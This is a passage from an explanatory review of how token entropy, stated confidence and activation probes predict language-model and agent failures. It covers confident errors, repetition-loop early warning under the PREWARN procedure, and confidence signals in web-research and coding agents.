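3. They took the mean and maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the full answer.
4. For each of these stretches they trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the ten resulting numbers.
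5. They scored each classifier by PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision against detection rate. A useless classifier scores the failure rate itself, and a perfect one scores 1.

A pairing of model and dataset counts as committed failure if the score peaks at an early stretch of the answer and then declines. The peak is called the "commitment point". If the full answer gives the best score, the pairing counts as persistent uncertainty. Of 23 pairings, 14 were committed and 9 persistent. Neither the model nor the task alone determined the type. For example, GPT-OSS-20B was persistent on grade-school arithmetic and committed on MATH-500, while the small Qwen3.5-2B was committed on both.

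Thoria and colleagues report that the framework's predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but the 14 committed pairings were bound to pass. A pairing is labelled "committed" only if an early stretch beats the full answer, which is also what the framework predicts for committed pairings. Of the nine persistent pairings, six behaved as predicted and three were too close to call. Picking the best of up to six stretches also favours the early ones, since one of them will often come out ahead by luck.

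The early peak was statistically solid for Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, for GPT-OSS-20B on the easier programming problems, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. Most of the other committed pairings had confidence intervals that included zero. When the results were pooled, stopping at the commitment point raised PR-AUC by only 0.013. Some of that gain may come from averaging, because a mean over 5,000 tokens dilutes any signal in the first 400. A monitor could avoid this dilution by storing its early reading.

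The 23 pairings are also a selected group, because Thoria and colleagues left out pairings with very high or very low failure rates in which the signals barely predicted failure. Two of these were Qwen3.5-9B on MATH-500, with an AUROC of 0.43, and Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level science questions, with 0.40. That is reasonable for studying when a signal peaks, but we can't use the 23 to estimate how often there is a signal at all.

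Committed failure could undermine repeated sampling, because if a model makes the same wrong commitment every time, 15 samples will agree on the wrong answer and the agreement will look like confidence. Thoria and colleagues tested this with three models on the science questions. Agreement among 15 answers predicted failure much better than the token signals from one answer, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42, and this was true even of the one committed model. Adding the token signals to the agreement rate helped slightly for all three models, but none of the gains was statistically distinguishable from zero. The gain was smallest for the committed model, at 0.026, although under the theory it should have been largest there. Committed failure may well exist, but on this evidence it doesn't make repeated sampling useless.

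### Wrong, certain, and able to answer correctly

A sharper test is to find questions that a model can demonstrably answer, then check whether it ever answers them wrongly with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test in three steps.

The experiment first tests whether the model knows the answer to a trivia question. The model answers six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times with some randomness. If all six answers match the reference exactly, the question counts as known. The model then gets the same question after a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, or a description, with a few spelling mistakes, of two students named Alice and Bob taking a hard test. If it now answers wrong, it has failed despite knowing the answer.

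The last step measures certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. The cut-off between "certain" and "uncertain" is the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain.

Those slightly odd introductions might have caused the errors, so Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with more ordinary prompts. Some told the model to be accurate, and others resembled requests from real users. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters still got about 4% to 12% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompts and the question set. When asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama 3.1 8B answered "polar bear" under the plain prompt and "Arctic fox" after an instruction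 to be truthful.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were high-certainty ones. As a share of all known questions that is much smaller. For Mistral 7B, about 5% of known questions in one trivia set went wrong under realistic prompts, and about 18% of such errors were certain by the token-probability measure. Multiplying these gives a bit under 1%. On a second set, Natural Questions, the same calculation gives between 3% and 4%. (The two percentages come from slightly different groups of prompts, so this is approximate.)

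Simhi and colleagues tested whether six correct answers out of six indicate knowledge by adding a correction to the model's internal activations. They computed the direction of the correction from the difference between true and false answers. The correction supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the model already contains the answer in some form. It fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had failed all six times. The difference supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors of both kinds remained.

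Mistral's high-certainty errors on Natural Questions tended to recur on the same questions when the prompt changed. The sets of these errors under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Something about those questions leads the model to be confidently wrong. If these were only the errors that any cut-off between two overlapping groups leaves on the wrong side, a new prompt should produce a fresh set.

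Gemma 2 was about as certain of its errors at 27 billion parameters as at 9 billion. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made models more certain of their errors. For the most confident 20% or so of Mistral's errors, the first-token probability was at least 0.5 in the raw model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. These are all small models from 2024 giving answers a few words long, and the rates for current large models could be quite different.

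Existing remedies do badly on these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tried three methods that withhold an answer when uncertainty is high, and all of them missed a sizeable share of the errors. This was almost inevitable, because the test selects errors for their certainty. The comparison in *HACK* is more informative because it includes methods that don't rely on uncertainty. Prompts that told the model to reflect or be careful caught the smallest share of the high-certainty errors, measures of certainty caught more, and activation probes caught more still. A probe trained on data deliberately filled with high-certainty errors did best, but it beat the general-purpose methods by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Confident errors apparently leave some trace in the activations that doesn't reach the output probabilities.

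### Long wrong runs with low entropy

A long run can also end in a wrong answer while its average entropy stays low. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same exam questions with and without a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by letting it call tools and returning the results to it. They tested the harnesses OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode.

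Entropy was measured for two of the models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on three sets of hard exam questions. Some long runs that gave wrong answers had low mean entropy, both when the model answered directly and when it worked through OpenCode. An alarm for high mean entropy would miss these runs.

The cause isn't clear. Repetition may account for some of the cases, since entropy falls when a model repeats itself. Zhou and colleagues found repetition in 37% of the wrong runs under OpenCode on one of these exams, with three models combined. Average entropy also depends on what the run contains. If 500 tokens of deliberation average 0.4 and the model then writes 9,500 tokens of predictable code and copied results at 0.05, the average for the run is 0.07. A harness that encourages long stretches of routine text will lower the average whether or not the answer is right.

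Entropy also often declined in the text following a tool's output, in runs that ended correctly and in runs that ended wrongly. This need not contradict the sharp rise that Dong and colleagues saw just after a tool call, because a brief jump followed by a long decline would fit both. Either way, a model that becomes more confident after reading a search result has not necessarily read it correctly. (Zhou and colleagues computed entropy from only the most likely tokens at each position, which makes all the values approximate.)

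### Why a learned falsehood looks like a fact

Some errors leave no sign in a model's probabilities because of how the model is trained. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of $-\log p(\text{next token})$ over a very large amount of text. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation appears in the text, whether or not the continuation is true.

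Suppose that 95 of 100 documents give the wrong year for some event and 5 give the right one. A model that has learned this text perfectly will put 0.95 on the wrong year and 0.05 on the right one. The entropy is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}.$$

If instead the 95 documents are right and the 5 are wrong, the entropy is still 0.20 nats. The probabilities are the same whichever answer is true, so no function of them can distinguish the two cases. Semantic entropy has the same problem, because most of the ten sampled answers will give the popular year whether or not it is correct.

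Facts that change after training are a similar case. If a company replaces its chief executive a month after the training text ends, the model's probability for the old name stays as high as it was when the name was correct. Wang and colleagues make the same exception for their own method, noting that errors from systematically wrong or outdated knowledge can occur at low uncertainty and usually need a correction to the model itself.

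*HACK* calls such an error an "uninformed guess", meaning a wrong answer given with high certainty by a model that lacks the right one. The name is a little misleading for a memorised falsehood, because the model has plenty of information but it is wrong.

### Guessing without saying so

People who use a chat assistant never see token probabilities. They see uncertainty only when the model puts it into words, such as "I don't know", and current models differ widely in how readily they do this.

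Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, created AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to answer its difficult questions wrongly than correctly.

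A year later, the leading models answer far more questions correctly, but not all of them reliably decline the ones they can't. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy and had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. In October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort.

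Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declines 12, so one in five of the 88 answers the user receives is wrong. With a rate of 4%, the user receives about 71 answers and only one is wrong. The same confident tone is therefore much stronger evidence of knowledge when the model has the lower rate.

A model with little knowledge can still have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest on the list, at 8%. Developers can train models to decline more or less often, and Artificial Analysis blames the way most tests are scored for encouraging guesses. If a wrong answer loses no points, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns 0, so a model trained for high scores should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages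 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

These figures cover only the wording of answers, and a model may still have high token entropy when its answer expresses no doubt. Operators therefore have reason to check the token probabilities where the provider returns them. Where it doesn't, they have to interpret the absence of "I don't know" in light of how that particular model usually responds.

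### Which errors can uncertainty reveal?

Most of the AUROC values above are between 0.65 and 0.80. A simple calculation shows what values like these could mean. Suppose that a share *c* of wrong answers have uncertainty scores that look exactly like those of right answers, and that every other wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The visible errors win all their comparisons and the invisible ones win half, so

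$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\times 1 + c\times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.80 would then mean that 40% of errors are invisible to the monitor. But the same 0.80 could arise if every error raised uncertainty a little. The difference affects what an operator gains by lowering the alarm threshold. If 40% of errors are invisible, then once the monitor has caught the other 60%, lowering the threshold further is no better than flagging answers at random. If every error raises uncertainty a little, a lower threshold always catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

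Probably only some wrong answers come with raised uncertainty. Uncertainty can reveal an error when the model's probability is divided among conflicting answers, as with a date it has only partly learned or a calculation that comes out differently on each attempt. It can't reveal a falsehood that the training text repeated consistently, or an answer that has become outdated since training. To catch those errors, someone has to compare the answer with an outside source.

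High-certainty errors on known questions are an intermediate case. Sampling the same prompt again may only repeat the mistake, but rewording the question could produce a conflicting answer, since by definition the model answered correctly under a different prompt. Rewording won't always work, because many of these errors recurred across prompts. Asking a second model is another option, since the three models in *HACK* knew many of the same facts but mostly went wrong on different ones.

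## Does the alarm come before the failure begins?

A monitor can warn of a failure only if its signal changes before the failure begins. Wrong answers tend to come with higher uncertainty, but that doesn't show when the uncertainty rises. The most direct test of timing is PREWARN, an evaluation procedure that De Negri and colleagues designed for any failure with an identifiable onset and applied to repetition loops.

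### The PREWARN procedure

1. Mark the onset of every failure.
2. Set the threshold on separate validation data to fit the false-alarm budget, and keep it from then on.
3. Run the monitor over the test responses and record the first token at which its score reaches the threshold.
4. Compare that token's position with the onset to see whether the alarm was an early warning or a detection.

The result that matters most here is the early-warning rate, the share of flagged failures whose first alarm comes before the onset.

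De Negri and colleagues had three open models (Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answer 3,630 prompts ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The prompts came from seven sources covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical reasoning. They kept two of the sources out of training and validation.

Responses that ended on their own counted as healthy. For those that hit the length limit, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the text was looping and quoted the words where the loop began. Human reviewers then read every response in the test data that had hit the limit. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of them, depending on the model. On Apertus, Claude had placed ten of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late, which would have made some alarms that came after the loop began appear to come before it. The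 figures below use the reviewers' onsets.

### Results at a 5% false-alarm budget

The table compares three monitors. The first averages token entropy over a window and flags text where the average is unusually low. The second is the frozen activation probe described earlier. The third flags each token at random with the same small probability, so that about 5% of healthy responses set off an alarm. On Apertus this probability is about 1 in 10,000, so a 4,096-token response has roughly a one-in-three chance of setting off an alarm.

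| Model and monitor | AUROC | Loops flagged | Flagged loops with a first alarm before the onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (116 loops): entropy | 0.997 | 100% | 11% | 536 tokens after |
| Apertus: random | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 after |
| Apertus: probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 before |
| Llama (284 loops): entropy | 0.966 | 84% | 12% | 964 after |
| Llama: random | 0.881 | 29% | 34% | 632 after |
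| Llama: probe | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 137 before |
| Mistral (315 loops): entropy | 0.993 | 97% | 8% | 496 after |
| Mistral: random | 0.903 | 35% | 17% | 1,254 after |
| Mistral: probe | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 108 after |

The entropy monitor flagged every loop on Apertus, but its first alarm came before the onset in only 11% of them. Random alarms came before the onset in 25% of the loops they flagged, but they missed two-thirds of the loops, so they warned of only 8% overall. On Llama, entropy and random alarms each warned of about 10% of all loops. Whether measured over flagged loops or all loops, the entropy monitor is close to useless as an early warning.

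On Apertus and Llama, the probe warned of most loops before they began. On Mistral it beat random alarms, but it mostly detected loops that had already started. Half of Mistral's loops also start within about the first 410 tokens, so a monitor has little text to use beforehand.

Rules that measure repetition in the text did somewhat better than entropy but much worse than the probe on Apertus and Llama. The best of them had an early-warning rate of 30% on Apertus, 36% on Llama and 20% on Mistral. They worked best with windows of 1,024 tokens or more, so they were largely measuring how repetitive the whole response had been.

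### Why doesn't AUROC show this?

AUROC compares the highest score in each response, wherever it occurs. In a looping response, that score usually comes after the repetition has become obvious. This is why the length-limit rule described earlier does well on AUROC even though its median alarm on Apertus comes 3,276 tokens after the failure begins.

Even an alarm based on random numbers separates looping responses from healthy ones with an AUROC of about 0.9. A looping response is longer than most healthy ones, so it contains more random numbers and its highest number tends to be higher.

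De Negri and colleagues also altered the scores of three probes without changing their AUROC. In one version, they kept the highest score in each response and set the rest to the minimum. In another, they kept all the scores but shuffled their order within the response. With false alarms capped at 1%, the first version gave a warning before the loop began in 1% to 2% of the loops it flagged, and the second did so in 95% to 96%. An AUROC of 0.999 is therefore compatible with almost any early-warning rate. Neither version could run in practice, because both need the whole response first.

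This affects which monitor a developer would choose. De Negri and colleagues trained probes in 27 different ways and ranked them on validation data, both by AUROC and by the share of tokens they flagged just before the onset. They then compared these rankings with the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that each probe flagged on test data. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 for the ranking by AUROC and 0.94 for the ranking by share of tokens flagged.

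### Entropy falls once a loop begins

The entropy monitor in this test looks for the opposite of a spike. Its score is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1+\bar H_t},$$

where $\bar H_t$ is the average entropy over the window. An average of 0.2 nats gives a score of 0.83, and 0.02 nats gives 0.98. This suits detection, because entropy falls inside a loop. But that fall can't begin until there is a cycle to repeat. The window adds to the delay, because much of its 256 or 512 tokens has to fill with confident text before the average drops far enough.

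The test therefore does not show whether entropy rises before a loop. Duan and colleagues found signs that it might. They compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples from reasoning models and found that high-entropy words such as "But" and "Wait" were most common just before the text began to repeat. In the cases they plotted, entropy dropped towards zero when the repetition began. The model had often been restating the same ideas in different words for some time before it repeated itself exactly.

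That evidence is indirect, because it comes from counting words associated with high entropy rather than from testing an alarm on entropy itself. It also applies only to loops of whole statements. Loops of digits, which are common in tasks like long division, had other triggers.

De Negri and colleagues report that Duan and colleagues' own probe-based alarm came 1,306 to 1,872 tokens before the failure. These leads are much longer than those in the PREWARN test, but the false-alarm rate was about five to seven times the budget in the table.

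### Is the probe responding to the coming loop?

If a probe detects something specific to an approaching loop, it should flag more tokens as the onset gets closer. On Apertus, the frozen probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the onset and 6% of earlier tokens. On Llama, the figures were 9% and 3%. On Mistral, they were 3% and 5%, so the rate did not rise.

Response length could explain part of the result. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes flag more tokens in healthy responses as those get longer. A probe that had only learned to recognise long responses would therefore give some early warnings. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but none of their six simple rules raises an alarm when a response passes a fixed length below the limit. Such a rule would be easy to test and might do fairly well.

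How early an alarm comes also depends on how the onset is defined. If each cycle were 150 tokens long, moving the onset from the start of the first cycle to the start of the second would make every alarm 150 tokens earlier relative to the onset. Mistral's median alarm would then be 42 tokens early instead of 108 tokens late, but the entropy monitor's median alarm would still be hundreds of tokens late.

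The probes warned less often on the two sources kept out of training, which contain competitive programming and medical questions. The frozen probe's early-warning rate fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. False alarms also fell, to less than 1% of healthy responses, so the threshold was stricter on these prompts than the operator intended. When the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of healthy responses to familiar prompts, the same probes had early-warning rates of 43%, 18% and 8%, close to their rates on the unfamiliar prompts. Much of the drop may therefore come from the threshold. If so, recalibrating it on the new prompts would help.

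The adapted probes described earlier gave erratic results on unfamiliar prompts. For Apertus, warnings came before nearly all of the 24 loops. One Llama probe warned before 95% of loops on the programming questions but only 2% on the medical ones. One Mistral probe had an early-warning rate that averaged 73% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

These results all concern loops in three fairly small models. PREWARN would work for any failure with a marked onset, but De Negri and colleagues haven't applied it to any other kind.

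### Warnings from the prompt alone

A monitor could also make its prediction before the model writes anything, because the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt already contain some information about the coming answer. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on those activations in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe makes no prediction when its confidence is below a cut-off, which they set so that at least 90% of its predictions on validation data were right.

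How often the probes could make a prediction depended on the behaviour:

- For whether the model would refuse or comply, on a set of malicious and harmless requests, they made predictions on 83% of the prompts. For whether it would decline to answer an unanswerable question, the share was 44% on one set of questions and 15% on another. Over 90% of these predictions were right.
- For whether an answer would break a required data format, they made predictions on at least 8% of prompts in two question sets, with at least 84% right, and on none in a third set.
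- For whether the model would give a low-confidence answer, they typically made predictions on about 4% of prompts.

Ashok and May got close to random results when they tried to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if recognising it takes knowledge the model lacks. The percentages above count correct predictions of success as well as failure, so they don't show what share of format errors, for example, the probe would catch.

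Other evidence suggests that some wrong answers are predictable. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded six models' activations at the last token of each trivia question. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}.$$

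The further a new question's activations lie along *w*, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. The AUROC for predicting correctness was between 0.73 and 0.83 on held-out trivia questions, between 0.73 and 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K mathematics problems. A direction trained on GSM8K did better on those problems, so the activations may contain information about correctness there in a form that training on trivia questions doesn't capture.

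The two studies may disagree because their questions and answers took different formats. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice because lucky guesses count as correct answers, which makes the labels less reliable. Their models also answered directly, whereas Ashok and May's wrote out an explanation first, and the prompt may contain no sign of a mistake made partway through an explanation.

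Part of the prediction also comes from the difficulty of the question, which a monitor could estimate without the model's activations. On the trivia set, a classifier given only the question text beat the activation direction for five of the six models. It did worse on the questions about cities, so the activations add something that carries over to new subjects. In a related result, *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) reports that activations from Qwen2.5 can be used to forecast the activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 while they answer.

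The model's uncertainty about the words of the prompt is another possible signal. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) measures it on sentences containing idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech, where the model has to decide whether the meaning is literal. A small classifier then predicts whether the model will misread the sentence. Its features include the entropy at each position, the negative log-probability of each word, and the number of spikes within the idiom, where a spike is a word to which the model gives a lower probability than the words on either side.

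F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. High values are misleading when a model is nearly always wrong. On one set, every simple baseline and the new features had an F1 of 98.9 for Llama-3.2-1B. A rule that always predicts an error would get the same score if the model were wrong about 98% of the time, so the features probably added nothing.

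The results for larger models are more informative. On idioms, the simple baselines reached at most 23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The new features reached 41, or 50 when the classifier was also given the idiom's location. For Qwen2.5-14B, the baselines scored 0 on four of the five sets and the features scored between 6 and 34. The features therefore provide some advance warning, but too little to rely on.

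A prediction made from the prompt alone gives the earliest possible warning, since it comes before the first token of the answer. But it can't distinguish between attempts at the same prompt. If a model loops on two attempts out of ten, all ten get the same score.

A monitor has more information if it waits for a short stretch of reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained on activations 48 tokens into the reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. (A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times; the term doesn't refer to repetition loops.) The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, the true value could easily be 0.08 higher or lower. The alarm would come before the answer, but the reasoning could already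 contain a mistake.

### The onset of a hallucination

Timing is easier to measure for hallucinations, because annotators can mark the words where an unsupported claim begins. Itkin used 2,700 answers based on source documents, 943 of which contained at least one unsupported passage. The detectors took 33 features of each token as input, including its log-probability and measures of whether the source supports the text.

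This study measures how quickly a detector reacts after a hallucination begins. Its theory assumes that the features follow one distribution before the onset and another afterwards, so there is no earlier signal to detect. De Negri and colleagues point out that the scoring also counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. The results therefore can't establish whether early warning is possible, but they show how hard it is to catch a hallucination once it has started.

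The theoretical minimum delay comes from a short calculation. If each token after the onset supplies *D* nats of evidence on average, and false alarms may occur once every $\gamma$ tokens, then for large $\gamma$

$$\text{average delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}.$$

At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a detector needs ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of evidence. Itkin estimates that the features provide 3.5 nats per token, which gives the 1.3-token minimum delay mentioned earlier. The best detector's score captured only 0.78 nats per token, which in theory allows a delay of about 5.9 tokens. Its actual delay was 11.5 tokens for the onsets it detected.

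An unsupported passage in this data lasts about 11 tokens on average, so a typical one is over before the alarm comes. The detector also missed about three-quarters of the onsets. If each miss is counted as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the detectors tested had an average delay of 56 to 66 tokens, in answers of about 120 tokens.

Itkin tested an additional uncertainty signal by generating five more answers to each prompt and scoring each token by how much those answers contradicted the sentence containing it. The scores added new information to the features, but the detector was no faster or more accurate.

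Uncertainty may spike briefly as the failure begins. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tested whether the first token of a hallucinated passage is easier to detect than the rest, using signals computed from the model's next-token scores. According to Itkin, the AUROC was near 0.8 for the first token and near 0.5 for later ones. This is consistent with a model that spreads probability across several names or numbers before writing one, then assigns high probability to the tokens that follow.

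An AUROC of 0.8 is of limited use when onsets are this rare. In Itkin's data, only about 0.44% of supported tokens are followed by the start of an unsupported passage. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary tokens would catch about 46% of first hallucinated tokens, and only one flag in 50 would be correct.

Even so, a late alarm can be useful if the user hasn't seen the text yet. A service could hold back the latest 15 tokens or so while it checks them. With Itkin's detector, that delay would often be long enough to stop an unsupported claim from reaching the user, but the detector catches only about a quarter of onsets.

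## Can uncertainty midway through a long agent task predict that it will fail?

Uncertainty midway through a task mostly can't predict failure in agents that research questions on the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three sets of hard questions. Two sets, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, ask for facts that take persistent searching to find. The third, Humanity's Last Exam, contains expert-level questions from many subjects. Each model attempted every question eight times, using a search engine and a tool that reads web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. Runs averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the question set.

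Nobody marked where the failing runs went wrong, so the researchers measured timing as a share of the run. At each step the agent stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four signals from its token probabilities, including perplexity and entropy. For runs with at least 11 steps, they calculated each signal's AUROC at every tenth of the run, using only the steps up to that point.

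At the end of the run, stated confidence predicted failure with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 pairings of model and question set. No signal exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on five signals never beat stated confidence alone.

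The table shows how this affects an alarm that fires when confidence is below a threshold. About 62% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would give a precision of 62%. The false-alarm rates are approximate because they are calculated from the other figures, which are averages over the 15 pairings.

| When the alarm checks | Threshold | Detection rate | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
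| Halfway | 80 | 62% | 68% | about 48% |
| Halfway | 90 | 96% | 64% | about 88% |
| At the end | 80 | 46% | 95% | about 4% |
| At the end | 90 | 76% | 88% | about 17% |

At the halfway point, the lower threshold would flag nearly half of the runs that go on to succeed. At the end, confidence detects failure well and can guide a decision to retry, but by then the run has used all its compute.

A weakness of the main experiment is that it had agents estimate how likely the next tool call was to return useful information, rather than how likely the task was to succeed. Li and colleagues therefore used two other prompts to ask one of the models for its chance of reaching the correct final answer. Prediction was still weak early in the task and improved sharply near the end.

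### Agents that change direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one of their examples, the agent has to identify someone who was headmaster of a school in the 1940s to 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. Its confidence is 70 and then 65 as it searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, 60 when it switches to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, and 55 when it combines the two clues. The combined search leads to Francis L. Bartels, the right answer. The agent's confidence rises to 85 when it opens his Wikipedia page and 95 when it confirms the answer.

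The agent's confidence fell as it got closer to the answer. An alarm for confidence below 60 would have gone off on the search that produced the lead.

The researchers looked for switches by matching phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They checked 200 runs by hand and found that almost every match was a real switch, but that the method missed about a quarter of real switches. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese set and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches.

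Confidence predicted a correct final answer better after the last switch. The rank correlation between the two was below 0.15 in each of the five steps before the switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions might cause both more switching and worse predictions, so the researchers sorted one model's BrowseComp runs by how often it answered each question correctly. For easy, medium and hard questions alike, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it.

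A monitor can't use this pattern directly, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run ends. Timing also confounds the comparison. BrowseComp runs contain a switch about every four steps, so the steps after the last switch are mostly near the end of the run, when an agent might judge its own work better for some other reason, such as having a candidate answer to check.

Path switching is likely part of the cause but not all of it. Early prediction was also poor on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs contain no detected switch. However, the AUROC figures cover only runs of 11 steps or more, in which switches are probably more common than in the set as a whole.

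Early prediction worked better on coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, across the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that coding agents change files and settings as they go, so an early mistake stays in place and constrains what follows, whereas a bad web search has no lasting effect. They also found an average of 2.1 switches per run, fewer than on BrowseComp but more than the 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The number of switches therefore can't by itself explain why failure is easier to predict on coding tasks, but the lasting effects of early mistakes might.

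The uncertainty signal may instead reflect how difficult the coding task is from the start. For one model, AUROC was 0.76 when the task was 20% complete and 0.78 at 70%. If the signal reflected problems building up during the task, AUROC should have risen more between those points.

### Customer service, and a score that may be upside down

Token probabilities have also predicted failure poorly on customer-service tasks, even when averaged over the whole run. In τ²-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer while looking up and changing records in a database. Oh and colleagues took complete runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 in its retail and telecom parts and averaged negative log-probability, entropy and stated confidence, each separately, over each run. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.69.

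Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *From Sequence to Structure* that the probability a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to its own text had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks. An AUROC of 0.205 is far from random guessing, although they describe both results as close to it. Reversing the score would raise the airline AUROC to 0.795, which would make it a fairly good predictor.

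So either the failing runs contained text to which the model assigned higher probability, or the calculation reversed the score. Ma and colleagues don't state whether they treated high or low scores as a sign of failure. In their main results, the same model and method score 0.547 on τ²-bench as a whole. Drawing any conclusion from the two low figures would be unwise.

High entropy can actually be a sign of success, though. In the web-research experiment, average entropy over the run had an AUROC of only 0.27 to 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the Qwen and GLM models under the same scoring. DeepSeek's successful runs therefore tended to have higher average entropy than its failures, and a high-entropy alarm would mostly have flagged successful runs. The *AlphaDiana* experiments also produced long, incorrect runs with low entropy. An operator has to check the direction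 of the signal for each model before setting a threshold.

### Agents that recognise failure late

A more direct approach is to ask the agent whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering search questions, fixing software bugs and running a simulated warehouse. The researchers then replayed each run to the model that had produced it and asked, after every turn, how much more of the budget (tokens, turns or, in the warehouse, money and storage space) the task would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

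In runs that failed, the models still treated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The models also tended to underestimate how much budget they would need, and for every model on every kind of task, the estimated range was too low more often than too high.

Even so, stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that the models spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the search questions. Such large savings seem inconsistent with the models recognizing failure in the last fifth of the run, especially since the rule would have stopped only 37% to 58% of the failed runs. But long runs use more tokens, so probably some long runs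 with an early "impossible" account for most of the savings, while many other failed runs had a late one or none.

The models made these judgements on recordings. In a live run, the question and its answer would become part of the agent's context and might change what it did next.

### Why good step estimates don't add up

An agent that can't judge its chance of completing a whole task might still be able to judge its chance of completing each step. A monitor could then multiply the step probabilities to estimate the chance that the task succeeds. This method fails even when the step estimates are perfectly calibrated, meaning that steps rated at 90%, for example, succeed 90% of the time.

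Lin and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *BAGEN*, use a coin example to show this in their survey of uncertainty in agents. Suppose a task has two steps and both must succeed.

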